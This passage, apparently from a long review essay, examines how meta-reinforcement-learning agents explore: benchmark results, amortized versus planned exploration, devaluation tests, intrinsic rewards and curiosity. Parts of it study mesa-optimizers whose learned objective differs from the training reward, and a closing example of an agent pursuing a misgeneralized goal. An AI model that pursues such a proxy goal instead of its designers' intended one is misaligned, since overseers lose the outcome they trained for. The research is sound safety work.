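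They compared MAGE with ordinary reinforcement learning and with their own run of LaMer:

| Task | Ordinary RL (GiGPO) | LaMer | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.414 | 0.602 | 0.672 |
| Kuhn Poker | 0.656 | 0.594 | 0.656 |
| ALFWorld | 0.883 | 0.898 | 0.914 |
| Sokoban | 0.719 | 0.688 | 0.773 |
| WebShop | 0.797 | 0.703 | 1.000 |

Tic-Tac-Toe is the main evidence for adaptation to opponents. Kuhn Poker adds little, because the untrained model already scored 0.648 out of a theoretical maximum of about 0.656. The comparison with LaMer is also uncertain. Jiang and colleagues had reported that LaMer scored 89.1% on this shopping task within three attempts, but it scored 70.3% in the rerun, so differences in the set-up evidently affect the score a lot.

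MAGE transferred well to new versions of its tasks. It scored 96.1% on new shopping tasks, against 68.8% for GiGPO, and 46.1% on Sokoban puzzles with three boxes after training on puzzles with two. Against a much stronger Tic-Tac-Toe opponent, which is almost impossible to beat, its rate of draws rose from 81.2% to 100%. But the main measure in *MAGE* counts a task as solved if the agent has succeeded at least once so far, so scores cannot fall. If the draws were counted this way, a player with a fixed 81.2% chance of drawing would reach 99.3% after three games without adapting.

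Better results also don't show that the agent has worked out how its opponent plays. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the reflection was to avoid illegal moves and start in the centre, which is good advice against any opponent. Training against varied opponents did help, though. An agent trained against a single opponent did slightly better against that opponent but took longer to reach a perfect record against the stronger one.

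### How well current general models explore

Most language models have no published training of this kind, and studies from 2025 found that they explored poorly in bandits. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that models often committed early to a bad arm unless the prompt explicitly told them to explore. GPT-4, now an old model, performed best. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) also found that models tended to keep choosing whatever had given reward so far. It compares two remedies, training a model to imitate UCB and training it with reinforcement learning, and examines whether losing less reward means that a model has learned a robust way to explore. It may not, since a greedy rule can also lose little reward when a bandit is short. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reported that a model's prior associations with words bias its exploration.

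The newest models do far better on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, so every exploratory action counts against the model.

The results depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and determines what stays in its context. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra,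 later reached 100% with a provider adapter.

Only scores from the same harness are comparable. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which many reports compare with Astra's 99.9%, came from the standard harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in the vendor's own harness, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard.

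The gap is largely due to memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves when the history grew too long. The model could see many of its past moves but not its reasoning for them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% without changing its weights. A low score may therefore reflect poor memory rather than poor exploration, as with AdA's plain recurrent version.

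Astra's efficiency is strong evidence that it explores well when it can remember. On 96% of levels in the Provider Adapter harness, it used fewer actions than the typical person who completed the level. ARC Prize also reports that it kept compact notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans. In another set-up, where Astra could run code, it wrote a program to navigate one maze game, added rules for combat and moving patrols as it met them, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what it observed. This is closer to explicit hypothesis testing than anything reported for AdA, but it doesn't show whether Astra chose its actions for the information they would provide.

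These scores aren't evidence for meta-RL in particular. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which leaves open whether any of the training rewarded exploration across attempts.

ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't test exploration when outcomes are noisy. Its games are deterministic, so trying a control once usually reveals what it does in that situation. In a bandit with random payoffs, one pull gives very little information about an arm's average payoff, and the agent has to decide how much more evidence to gather. A near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore doesn't measure how close a model comes to Bayes-optimal exploration in noisy environments.

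## Whether the learned policy is an amortized instrumental strategy

An agent's scores measure how well it explores, but not how it decides to explore. A network that tries arm B first may calculate during the task that the information is worth more than the reward it gives up. Or training may have stored that choice in its weights, so that the network makes no such calculation. The network may even have learned to value information for its own sake. All three kinds of agent could earn the same reward in training, so other evidence is needed to distinguish them.

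### Paying for a computation once

In probability theory, inference means working back from evidence to its likely causes. The simplest way is to start afresh with every question. Amortized inference does much of the computing in advance, so that many different questions can then be answered quickly. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) describes programs that do this by learning the steps that lead from observations back to causes.

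Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, found signs that people do something similar. They told volunteers that an enemy was bribing the officers of an army. The general defects with probability 0.5, and every other officer defects with probability 0.7 if their superior does and 0.3 if not. They asked whether an officer had defected, given what two subordinates did. If both defected, the probability is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. A harder question, about the officer's own superior, included the easier one as a step.

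Half of the 146 volunteers got the easier question first. In this group, people's answers to the harder question correlated with what their earlier answers implied (r = 0.28). There was no such correlation among those who got the harder question first (r = −0.11). In a second experiment, people answered the harder question faster if they had already seen the easier one. The correlation is weak, but together the experiments illustrate how reusing a stored result typically saves time and carries over any error in it.

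The 2026 review *Everything Is Prediction* distinguishes amortized inference, which shares a computation across problems, from online inference, which updates an answer as evidence arrives within one problem. An RL² network does both, using its weights for amortized inference and its hidden state for online inference.

*Hybrid predictive coding* defines the *amortization gap* as the performance lost by sharing one set of parameters across all cases instead of optimising them for each case. The gap is often larger in unfamiliar cases. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* points out that amortized inference can still generalise to new inputs, although fresh computation should help most in novel situations.

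The two-armed bandit, where A always gives 0.5 and B is the better arm in 30% of tasks, shows what a network could store about exploration. With ten pulls, a planner compares the 1.35 that the information is worth with the 0.2 it costs. But the results of all such comparisons fit into one short rule:

- If you know which kind of arm B you have, pull the better arm.
- If you don't know, pull B when at least three pulls remain, and otherwise pull A.

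An agent that follows this rule is Bayes-optimal but never calculates the value of information. Either someone did that calculation earlier, or a training algorithm found the rule by trial and error.

### How many tasks repay the training

A simple model, which is only illustrative, shows when storing a rule is cheaper than planning. Let C be the one-off cost of training, p the cost of planning afresh in one task, and c the cost of using the stored rule in one task. Let L be the average reward lost per task because the rule fits imperfectly, and measure everything in the same units. Over N tasks, planning costs Np, while the stored rule costs C + N(c + L). The rule becomes cheaper after

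N = C / (p − c − L)

tasks, provided that p − c is greater than L. If it isn't, the rule never pays for itself.

Suppose C = 100,000, p = 5, c = 0.1 and L = 0.9. Each task then saves 4, so the savings offset the training after 25,000 tasks. If the tasks change so that L rises to 4.4, each task saves only 0.5, and offsetting the training takes 200,000 tasks. If L stays at 0.9 but only one task in ten requires the agent to find anything out, and p, c and L are all zero in the others, it takes 250,000 tasks.

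Exploration therefore depends on two kinds of repetition. The same task has to continue within a block, as Rentschler and Roberts's experiments confirmed. The need for the same sort of information also has to recur across blocks, and this second repetition offsets C.

Gershman and Goodman expect frequent inferences to be better candidates for storage than rare ones, since memory is limited. This fits AdA's failure at Spacer Tool, where it had to push objects without touching them, a situation that almost never arises in XLand. But one failure is weak evidence, and AdA may have been unable to push the objects that way.

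A different model seems to point the other way. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, ask when training will produce a network that searches for good actions itself. They suppose that there are N kinds of situation, each requiring a completely different policy. Training has a total of P bits of "optimization power", where each bit halves the number of policies still in the running. It can spend f(x) of this on building a network that contributes x bits of its own in every situation, and spread the rest over the N situations. Each situation then gets

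(P − f(x))/N + x.

For example, if P = 1,000, x = 20 and f(x) = 400, then with 10 situations, using all the capacity for stored policies gives each situation 100 bits, while building the searcher gives each one 60 + 20 = 80. With 100 situations, each one gets 10 bits from stored policies alone, or 6 + 20 = 26 with the searcher. The searcher is better whenever there are more than 20 situations.

More tasks favour storage in the break-even model and search in Hubinger and colleagues' model, because the first assumes that tasks can share a rule and the second assumes that they can't. XLand's vast number of tasks is a weaker argument for search than it seems, since a single rule, such as "combine objects you haven't tried together, and don't repeat a failure", is useful in a huge number of them. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N is vague because environments can differ in their details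 and still have the same high-level structure. For exploration, N may be much smaller than the number of tasks.

Neither model describes what a training algorithm does. RL² training raises reward without comparing C with p. The network also uses the same amount of computation on every step, however easy the decision. The break-even model therefore explains why a designer might choose meta-RL, but it does not show whether the resulting network plans.

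### Three explanations of the same behaviour

Three different agents could explore in the same way:

- A *planner* predicts what it might learn from an action and how its later choices would improve. It explores if the improvement outweighs the cost.
- A *rule-follower* goes straight from its belief and the time left to an action. Training has already taken the value of information into account.
- An *information-seeker* treats learning about the task as part of what it is trying to achieve, alongside reward.

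The information-seeker also relies on amortization, but training has stored a goal instead of an action. Hubinger and colleagues call this "proxy choice as pre-computation". Their example is evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but gave them a direct concern for food, company and the avoidance of pain. A child who cared only about descendants would have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain for its own sake takes far less computation. Similarly, a network could pursue information without calculating what it is useful for. Evidence that exploration is amortized therefore does not by itself show that it is still instrumental.

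All three agents can behave the same way in the two-armed bandit. Suppose every training block has ten pulls. The planner and the rule-follower both try B first and then keep the better arm. The information-seeker looks only one pull ahead but adds 0.25 to the reward for every bit it expects to learn. Learning which kind of arm B is provides 0.88 bits, so the first pull of B has a total value of 0.3 + 0.22 = 0.52, just above A's 0.5. After that pull there is nothing left to learn, so the information-seeker also keeps the better arm, and all three agents average a total reward of 6.15 per block.

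Training scores only what the agents do, so it can't select between them here. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. An agent that wants to press the button and an agent that wants the lamp lit behave identically, even if only the lamp earns reward.

More varied training helps only a little. Suppose blocks have between one and ten pulls, all equally likely, and the agent knows how many remain. The information-seeker now explores too much in the two shortest kinds of block, losing 0.2 when there is one pull and 0.05 when there are two. Averaged over all blocks, it loses 0.025 from an optimal average of 3.25, or less than 1%. Training favours correcting the mistake, but noise could easily hide such a small difference.

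### Devaluation tests

A devaluation test makes information useless and checks whether the agent still seeks it. The tests below are original designs for the two-armed bandit, not published experiments, and they assume an agent trained on blocks of one to ten pulls.

Giving the agent a block with only one pull makes information useless in a way the agent is familiar with. The planner chooses A because it has no later choice that information could improve. The rule-follower also chooses A because its rule covers this case. An information-seeker would choose B if its bonus were fixed, but training may have taught it to ignore the bonus when one pull remains. Choosing A is therefore compatible with all three explanations.

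In the unfamiliar case, the agent gets ten pulls, but a signal indicates that B will lock after the first pull, leaving only A. For the test to be fair, training has to include this signal, but only in blocks where a display shows what B pays, so that the agent can learn what the lock does without ever facing it while undecided. In the test, the display is off. Trying B first yields 0.3 + 9 × 0.5 = 4.8 on average, and staying with A yields 5, so a planner should stay with A. An agent with a stored rule to choose B when undecided with ten pulls left will try B, and so will the information-seeker.

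A new button reveals which kind of arm B is. Pressing it reduces the reward by 0.1 but doesn't use up a pull. The agent must know what the button does without ever having earned reward by pressing it. A language model could learn this from a description, but an RL² network would need to see the environment press the button during training.

The researchers offer the button at two points. The first is before the first of ten pulls, when the button is useful because an agent that presses it averages 6.5 − 0.1 = 6.4, compared with 6.15 for trying B. The second is in a separate block with one pull, where B is locked from the start and every agent has to pull A. The button becomes available only after that pull, when the answer can't affect anything. The planner should press the button only at the first point. The rule-follower should press it at neither, since its rule applies only to the arms.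 The information-seeker should press it at both, because it values the answer at 0.22 and pressing subtracts only 0.1 from its reward.

| Situation | Planner | Rule-follower | Information-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pull | A | A | B, unless training has corrected it |
| Ten pulls, B about to lock | A | B | B |
| Button before ten pulls | Press | Don't press | Press |
| Button after the last pull | Don't press | Don't press | Press |

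The rows together separate all three, though no single row does. The useful button also serves as a control. If an agent never presses it, the agent may not understand buttons, so we can't conclude anything from its ignoring the useless one.

An agent following a stored rule might still look like a planner in these tests if the rule is flexible enough to generalise to the lock, and a planner might look like a rule-follower if its model of the lock is poor. An agent trained in a world like XLand may also have a stored rule to try anything new, and would press the otherwise useless button for that reason. The researchers could check for this by adding a second button that carries the same penalty but reveals nothing. An agent following a novelty rule would be equally likely to press either button, while an agent seeking information would press only the one that reveals the answer.

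### What existing results support

Where a behaviour came from and what drives it now are separate questions. The origin is easier to study, because researchers can change the training and see whether exploration still develops.

In ordinary meta-RL, exploration mostly has an instrumental origin, because training credits it with the rewards of later attempts, as Liu and colleagues describe. The chicken-and-egg problem is evidence for this. RL² did far better when Norman and Clune removed the safe reward that agents had to give up to explore. If exploration had developed regardless of its usefulness, removing that reward should have made little difference.

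Rentschler and Roberts' bandit agent is an exception. It explored even when training gave no credit for later attempts, so the development of its exploration can't be explained by information leading to later reward. The exploration was a by-product of pursuing the next reward, whether it came from pseudo-Thompson sampling or from a greedy agent leaving arms that failed. In their gridworld, however, removing that credit lowered the score, so later reward contributed there.

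Rentschler and Roberts compare their agent to a child playing hide-and-seek, who checks unfamiliar spots to win and not out of curiosity. They define exploration as choosing actions "with the aim of acquiring information", but they measure it mainly by total reward. An agent can earn a high total reward without that aim, and the bandit agent trained without credit for later attempts may be an example.

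Copied exploration is another exception. Laskin and colleagues' transformer only imitated other agents, so its exploration is amortized, but whether exploring was useful to the transformer played no part in how it learned to explore. The instrumental reason for exploring comes from the source algorithm and the people who designed it.

Such a copy could also fail a devaluation test even though it doesn't value information. The UCB1 rule doesn't depend on how many pulls remain, so a faithful copy may still try an uncertain arm on the last pull. The test with a new button helps rule this out, because UCB1 has no term for the button and nothing in a copy of it would favor pressing it.

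There is less evidence about what drives exploration after training. AdA's performance in blocks of one attempt comes closest to a devaluation test. AdA matched an agent trained only on single attempts, so it wasn't wasting its one attempt on learning things for later. This result fits planning and a stored rule that depends on the number of attempts left equally well. It counts only against an agent that seeks information even when doing so noticeably reduces its reward.

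Even that conclusion needs care, because a devaluation test works only if the agent gives something up for information when the information *is* useful, and AdA showed no sign of doing so even in longer blocks. Its training also included single attempts, so the planner and the rule-follower should behave the same way there.

AdA's design is slightly more informative. Its learned model predicts only about half a second ahead, and *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes no search through possible futures before each action. Any planning over a whole attempt would have to happen inside the transformer, and nobody has looked for it there.

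Stored rules are also enough to explain the results from simpler tasks, such as Mikulik and colleagues' bandits and the two-step task, but that doesn't rule out planning.

Failures on unfamiliar tasks do not show that an agent relies on stored rules, because planners can fail in the same way. A network trained on bandits whose payoff probabilities add up to 1 will misjudge independent arms, and so will a perfect planner that still assumes the old distribution. A better test leaves the agent's beliefs correct and changes only what it can do with the information, as the lock on arm B does.

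### The dispute about internal search

Meta-RL has also prompted a dispute among AI safety researchers over whether these networks have themselves become optimizers. Some of the neuroscientists behind DeepMind's early experiments described the trained network's adaptation as a second learning algorithm that emerged without anyone designing it. This alarmed several commentators, who worried that if training so readily produces a second learner, that learner might pursue goals that differ from the training objective.

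Critics replied that ordinary theory already predicts improvement with frozen weights, so it provides almost no evidence of internal search. When an agent can't see which task it faces, a good policy has to depend on what has happened so far. A network that tries several arms and settles on the best is responding to its observations, just as a network that plays Pong responds to the position of the ball. One critic added that a rule such as usually choosing the option with the highest recent reward would be enough for some of the tasks.

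Defenders of the stronger interpretation answered that the networks do more than repeat recent successes, since they seem to track the statistics a Bayes-optimal agent needs. The earlier tests on bandits showed that the networks do track these statistics. But an agent can track a belief without searching through possible actions, just as a thermostat tracks the temperature and acts on it without comparing plans.

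This comparison led to a proposed distinction between *search*, which generates options and evaluates them, and *control*, which responds directly to the situation. The boundary between a fixed model and a learning algorithm is less clear. A network that predicts the weather needs only a fixed rule if rain always lasts two days. If rainy spells follow different patterns in different years, the network has to infer the current pattern from recent days, and its predictions improve with more data. When the patterns vary enough, a good model of the weather becomes hard to distinguish from a general learning algorithm.

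Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer more strictly, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. They call a trained network that does this a *mesa-optimizer*, and its objective a *mesa-objective*. The definition depends on a system's internal structure rather than its behaviour. A bottle cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for ways of doing so.

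By this definition, the planner is a mesa-optimizer and the rule-follower is not, even if they always act alike. The information-seeker qualifies only if it searches for actions that will give it information. Hubinger and colleagues cite Duan and colleagues' work as evidence that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms. But Duan and colleagues measured only performance, so their results can't establish that an RL² network meets the definition. The critics are right about this, but their argument doesn't show that internal search is absent. To find out, researchers have to examine a network's internal computations.

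### Planning inside a Sokoban network

The clearest evidence of learned planning comes from the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a recurrent network trained with a model-free algorithm. Nobody gave the network a model of the game or a search procedure. Its memory has the same layout as the board, and it runs three rounds of computation before each move.

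Bush and colleagues require a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and use them to guide its actions. They first trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the network's memory. The probes could predict which way the network would later push a box off each square. Together, these predictions traced routes from boxes to targets.

The routes developed over several rounds of computation, extending forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. Its plans became more accurate when Bush and colleagues made it wait five steps before moving, which would not be expected of a fixed rule that had already given its answer.

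To test whether the plans caused the moves, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route and altered the network's memory to favour the long one. Changes to the agent's own route made the network take the long way in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer altered, compared with about 30% for random changes of similar size. Changes to a box's route succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random ones.

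Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the mechanism in a similar network. Parts of its memory, which they call path channels, each represent movement in one direction. The network's weights extend a path square by square. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal spreads back along it and erases it. When two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Erasing what 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels.

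Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. They also report that the network's objective differs from its training reward. Training deducted 0.1 for every step, but the path channels don't represent the length of a path. The network usually takes the shorter route because a shorter path connects to its target sooner and then suppresses its rivals. The researchers were able to exploit this to make the network choose the longer route. Whether the network fully meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on whether the strength of a path counts as an explicitly represented objective.

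This network therefore plans and amortizes at the same time. It works out each route afresh, but training has built the preference for short routes into the way it plans. A learned explorer could do both too. In the task where treasure is hidden in tall grass, for example, an agent might plan its route up the mountain but rely on a stored rule to go to the top when it doesn't know where the treasure is. Language models that reason in text also work things out afresh before they act, though training may have fixed what kinds of experiment they consider.

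Sokoban does not test exploration, because the whole board is visible and every move has a predictable result. To plan exploration, a network would have to predict how its beliefs might change and what it would do then. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

Their method could nevertheless be applied to the two-armed bandit. Before the first of ten pulls, a planner should represent two possible futures after trying B, one worth 9 over the remaining pulls and one worth 4.5. Finding both values in the network's memory would not show that it plans, since it might not use them. Researchers could test this by changing the stored 9 to 4.5, so that trying B would appear to be worth 0.3 + 4.5 = 4.8, less than the 5 from staying with A. A planner should then switch to A, while a rule-follower should still try B.

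## Whether exploration can come to be valued for its own sake

An agent that seeks information as a goal can do as well as one that works out how the information will help it get reward later. In the two-armed bandit with ten pulls, the agent with a bonus for learning got the best possible score, even though it planned only one pull ahead. An agent that can't foresee the benefits of exploring may therefore earn more of the reward its designer cares about if it values exploration directly.

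### Why a limited agent may need a different goal

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a definition. A designer, or evolution, judges an agent's whole life by a fitness function F. The agent learns from a reward function r, which may be different. The *optimal reward function* is the one that produces the highest average fitness:

r* = arg max E[F(h)],

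where the maximum is over reward functions and h is the history of an agent learning with r in a randomly drawn environment. The candidates include rewards that simply copy fitness, so the optimal reward function can't do worse than those and may do better.

In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, a simulated animal lived on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 on every step when it was not hungry. Water added no fitness, but the animal couldn't eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that outperformed the best fitness-based one penalised thirst. But the penalty had to be small. Some reward functions made drinking so attractive that the animal was rarely thirsty but had low fitness.

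In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues found a similar result for exploration. A simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm that it could see only when it reached it. When the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared in another corridor. The bird could plan, but its model of the world did not record which corridors it had just found empty. Its reward was a weighted sum of two terms, one for eating and one equal to 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same situation.

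| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Eating (weight 0.147) and neglected actions (weight 0.989) | 408.7 |

When the bird was rewarded only for eating, it usually got stuck, because its model wrongly predicted worms where it had eaten before. The best reward function gave trying neglected actions almost seven times the weight of eating. The bird earned the reward for neglected actions whether or not it found a worm, so exploring was a goal in its own right.

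The advantage depends on the bird's limitations. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) made the worm visible and varied how many steps ahead the bird could plan. Rewarding neglected actions helped most at intermediate planning depths. This reward made no difference to a bird that could plan eight steps ahead, far enough to reach any worm. When the worm was hidden again, a bird that kept track of where it might be ate 0.115 worms per step, compared with 0.075 for the bird with the exploration reward. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without such limits gains nothing from a goal different from its designer's.

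If so, agents that can plan their exploration, or that already have a good stored rule for it, have less reason to value information directly. In all these experiments, the researchers also searched for a good reward function and gave it to the agent. The results therefore show that valuing information directly can be useful, but not that a network trained on the designer's reward will come to do so.

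### A reward function learned over whole lifetimes

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, replaced the search over fixed formulas with training. Their method works with "lifetimes", each made up of many attempts at a task. A lifetime is like a block, except that the agent learns by changing its weights:

1. Draw a task and give the agent's policy new random weights.
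2. At each step, a recurrent network reads the history of the lifetime so far and outputs a reward.
3. Update the policy to earn more of this learned reward within an attempt. The policy does not train on the task's own reward.
4. Adjust the reward network so that the policy's updates lead to more of the task's own reward over the whole lifetime.

Only the reward network carries over to the next lifetime. Its weights η affect behaviour indirectly, by changing how the policy's weights θ develop. The gradient for step 4 is therefore the average of

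G_life × ∇_θ log π(a|s) × ∇_η θ,

where G_life is the task reward from that point to the end of the lifetime. The last factor measures how a change in the reward network would have changed the policy. A lifetime can involve thousands of policy updates, so Zheng and colleagues traced this effect through only a limited number of them and used a learned estimate of the reward still to come.

In the Empty Rooms task, the agent had 200 attempts to find and revisit a hidden goal. Until the agent found the goal, the learned reward favoured places it had not visited. Afterwards, the reward favoured the goal and no longer encouraged exploration. Two hand-designed bonuses, one for rarely visited states and one for prediction errors, continued to draw the agent away from the goal.

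A second task required the agent to give up reward to explore. Each object had a fixed value for a lifetime, drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 for object A, −0.5 to 0 for B, and 0 to 0.5 for C. Always choosing C averages 0.25 per attempt. A first visit to A averages 0, but an agent that knows the values of A and C can choose the better one and average about 0.40. With the learned reward, the agent visited A and C in the first two attempts, then returned to whichever was better. The learned reward discouraged visits to B throughout. Performance on this task was worse when Zheng and colleagues trained the reward network on the return from single attempts instead of whole lifetimes.

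The learned reward also worked for agents unlike those in its training. It could train agents whose left/right and up/down actions were swapped, agents that could also move diagonally, and agents that used a different learning algorithm, Q-learning. RL² did better than the learned reward on the original tasks, because its policy could already move around and explore, while agents trained with the learned reward had to learn from scratch. But RL² did poorly when the directions were swapped. Zheng and colleagues' explanation is that the reward network stores knowledge of *what* to achieve, while a policy stores knowledge of *how* to act.

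Training can therefore store exploration as a goal, and a new agent can pursue that goal by different means. At least in familiar tasks, the goal also depended on whether exploring was useful, since the reward for exploring disappeared once there was nothing more to find. But Zheng and colleagues built in a separate network to hold the goal. An ordinary RL² network lacks one, so we can't infer from their results whether it would learn such a goal or only a way to act.

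### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers who reward exploration during training risk producing an agent that continues to explore after it has stopped being useful. Lidayan and colleagues analyse this risk by splitting the value of a situation into two parts. For visible state s and history h, with h₀ the empty history,

V*(s, h) = V*(s, h₀) + [V*(s, h) − V*(s, h₀)].

The first term is the *value of opportunity*, or what the state would be worth to an optimal agent that had learned nothing yet. The term in brackets is the *value of information*, the difference made by what the agent has learned.

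This definition puts the average value of learning about arm B in the ten-pull bandit at 0.35 instead of 1.35. An agent that still knows nothing expects 5.5 from the remaining nine pulls, so the value of information is 9 − 5.5 = 3.5 if B is good and 4.5 − 5.5 = −1 if B is bad. Learning that B is bad has a negative value, even though it improves the agent's next choice, because the agent also learns that the task is worse than expected.

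This split explains why a bonus for prediction errors can trap an agent in front of a television that changes channels at random. The bonus rewards surprise as a sign of valuable information. Surprise is often such a sign in an unexplored part of a maze, but random channels remain surprising however long the agent watches. The agent keeps receiving the bonus, although nothing it sees can help it earn more task reward.

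Lidayan and colleagues propose bonuses that depend on a *potential* φ, a number assigned to each history. The bonus for a step is

F = γφ(h′) − φ(h),

where h′ is the history after the step. The agent gains when the potential rises and loses when it falls. Over a whole block, the discounted bonuses cancel except for terms at the start and end. The starting term is the same for every policy, and in an endless discounted process with a bounded potential the final term shrinks to nothing. In a finite block, returning the potential to zero at the end has the same effect.

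Suppose the potential in the bandit is 0.22 once the agent knows which kind of arm B it has, and 0 before that and after the block ends. In a block with one pull, trying B earns 0.3 + 0.22 − 0.22 = 0.3, which is still less than the 0.5 from A. If the agent could keep the 0.22, B would be worth 0.52 and the agent would explore for no benefit.

Lidayan and colleagues prove that potential-based bonuses always leave the Bayes-optimal policy optimal, and that any other bonus changes what is optimal in some distribution of tasks. They tested this by training a recurrent agent on a two-armed bandit with ten pulls, where one arm gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Without a bonus, the agent explored too much early in training and slowly learned to stop. When the potential was how many times the agent had pulled whichever arm gave a reward first, the agent learned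 to exploit sooner and still reached the optimal strategy.

When they used that number directly as a bonus, the agent never reached the optimum. If the worse arm gave a reward on the first pull of the block, the agent stayed with it, even though two failures after that reward make the odds nine to one that the other arm is better. The experiment is good evidence that potential-based bonuses are safer, but it doesn't test whether they help an agent learn exploration that gives up immediate reward. The agent was exploring too much to begin with, and pulls of either arm are equally informative because the two reward probabilities add up to 1.

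A bonus for varied behaviour had a more lasting effect in another of their experiments, where only one of 100 levers gave a reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent tried more levers when given a potential equal to the number of different levers tried so far, and then settled on the right one. When it was instead given a bonus for varying its recent choices, it found the right lever but kept leaving it to pull others.

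Potential-based rewards don't change the optimal policy, but Singh and colleagues point out that this also prevents them from providing the lasting incentive that a limited agent may need. The bird with the inadequate model did well because its reward changed which behaviour was best according to that model. The theorem also doesn't cover motives. When agents with different motives all behave optimally, as a planner and an information-seeker do in blocks of ten pulls, it doesn't predict which kind training will produce.

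### Curiosity in people and animals

Evolution may be a precedent for an outer loop that turns something useful into a goal. Psychologists once thought that curiosity was learned. According to Clark Hull's drive theory, animals seek to reduce hunger, thirst and other basic needs, and anything that regularly comes before relief becomes rewarding too. In this theory, an animal explores because exploring has led to food or safety during its own life.

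Singh and colleagues review several findings against the view that exploration is rewarding only because it has been learned to lead to basic rewards such as food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn this link. A learned reward loses its effect unless it continues to predict a basic reward, whereas the opportunity to explore stays rewarding. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one.

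Curiosity can have an instrumental origin. Singh and colleagues think evolution made exploration rewarding because it helped animals survive and reproduce. They see no sharp boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation, because even eating and sex only make reproductive success more likely, and what we call intrinsic rewards are just less directly connected to it.

*Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues) likewise separates why animals are curious from what they are curious about. It cites experiments in which people risked an electric shock to learn how a magic trick worked, and monkeys gave up juice for information about future rewards. The monkey experiment resembles offering an agent the button after its last pull, provided the monkeys couldn't use the information to change those rewards.

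Gruaz and colleagues also simulated agents that sought one of six things, including novelty, surprise and information gain. Information gain was usually best for discovering every state and building an accurate model, while novelty was best for visiting all states evenly. Agents that sought both came close to the best performance on all three measures and also collected external rewards well. But the ranking of the six depended heavily on the environment.

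Peterson and Verstynen (2022) give a more radical account in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*. They argue that animals should explore purely to learn, with curiosity fully independent of reward. They measure the value of an observation by how much it changes the animal's memory. Under their rule, the animal seeks information when it is worth more than the available reward, and otherwise seeks reward. A "boredom" threshold stops the animal from pursuing information of very little value.

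In simulated bandits, this rule earned at least as much reward as the standard methods. It did especially well when early rewards were misleading, a condition in which most of the other methods did little better than chance. These results support the idea that curiosity can be useful as an independent goal. However, Peterson and Verstynen prove their rule optimal for a total that counts the larger of information value and reward at each step, rather than for total reward. An agent judged on reward alone still faces the original dilemma of how much reward to give up for information. They also assume, without proof, that information and reward are equally important.

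Animals are evidence that an outer process can select for exploration because it is useful and still produce individuals that value it for its own sake. The parallel with meta-RL is imperfect because evolution shaped a reward system from which each animal then learns, as in Zheng and colleagues' method, whereas RL² trains the exploring policy directly.

### Exploring in pursuit of the wrong goal

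The difference between instrumental and intrinsic exploration could matter for safety if training gives an agent the wrong goal. An online discussion among AI safety researchers included the argument that instrumental exploration helps an agent pursue its existing goal but doesn't help correct that goal.

Suppose an agent trains in small mazes with a green arrow at the exit. Its designers want it to reach the exit, but it learns to reach the arrow. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else, the agent may explore efficiently until it finds the arrow. It has no reason to test whether its designers meant the arrow or the exit. Better exploration makes the agent more capable but doesn't bring its goal closer to theirs.

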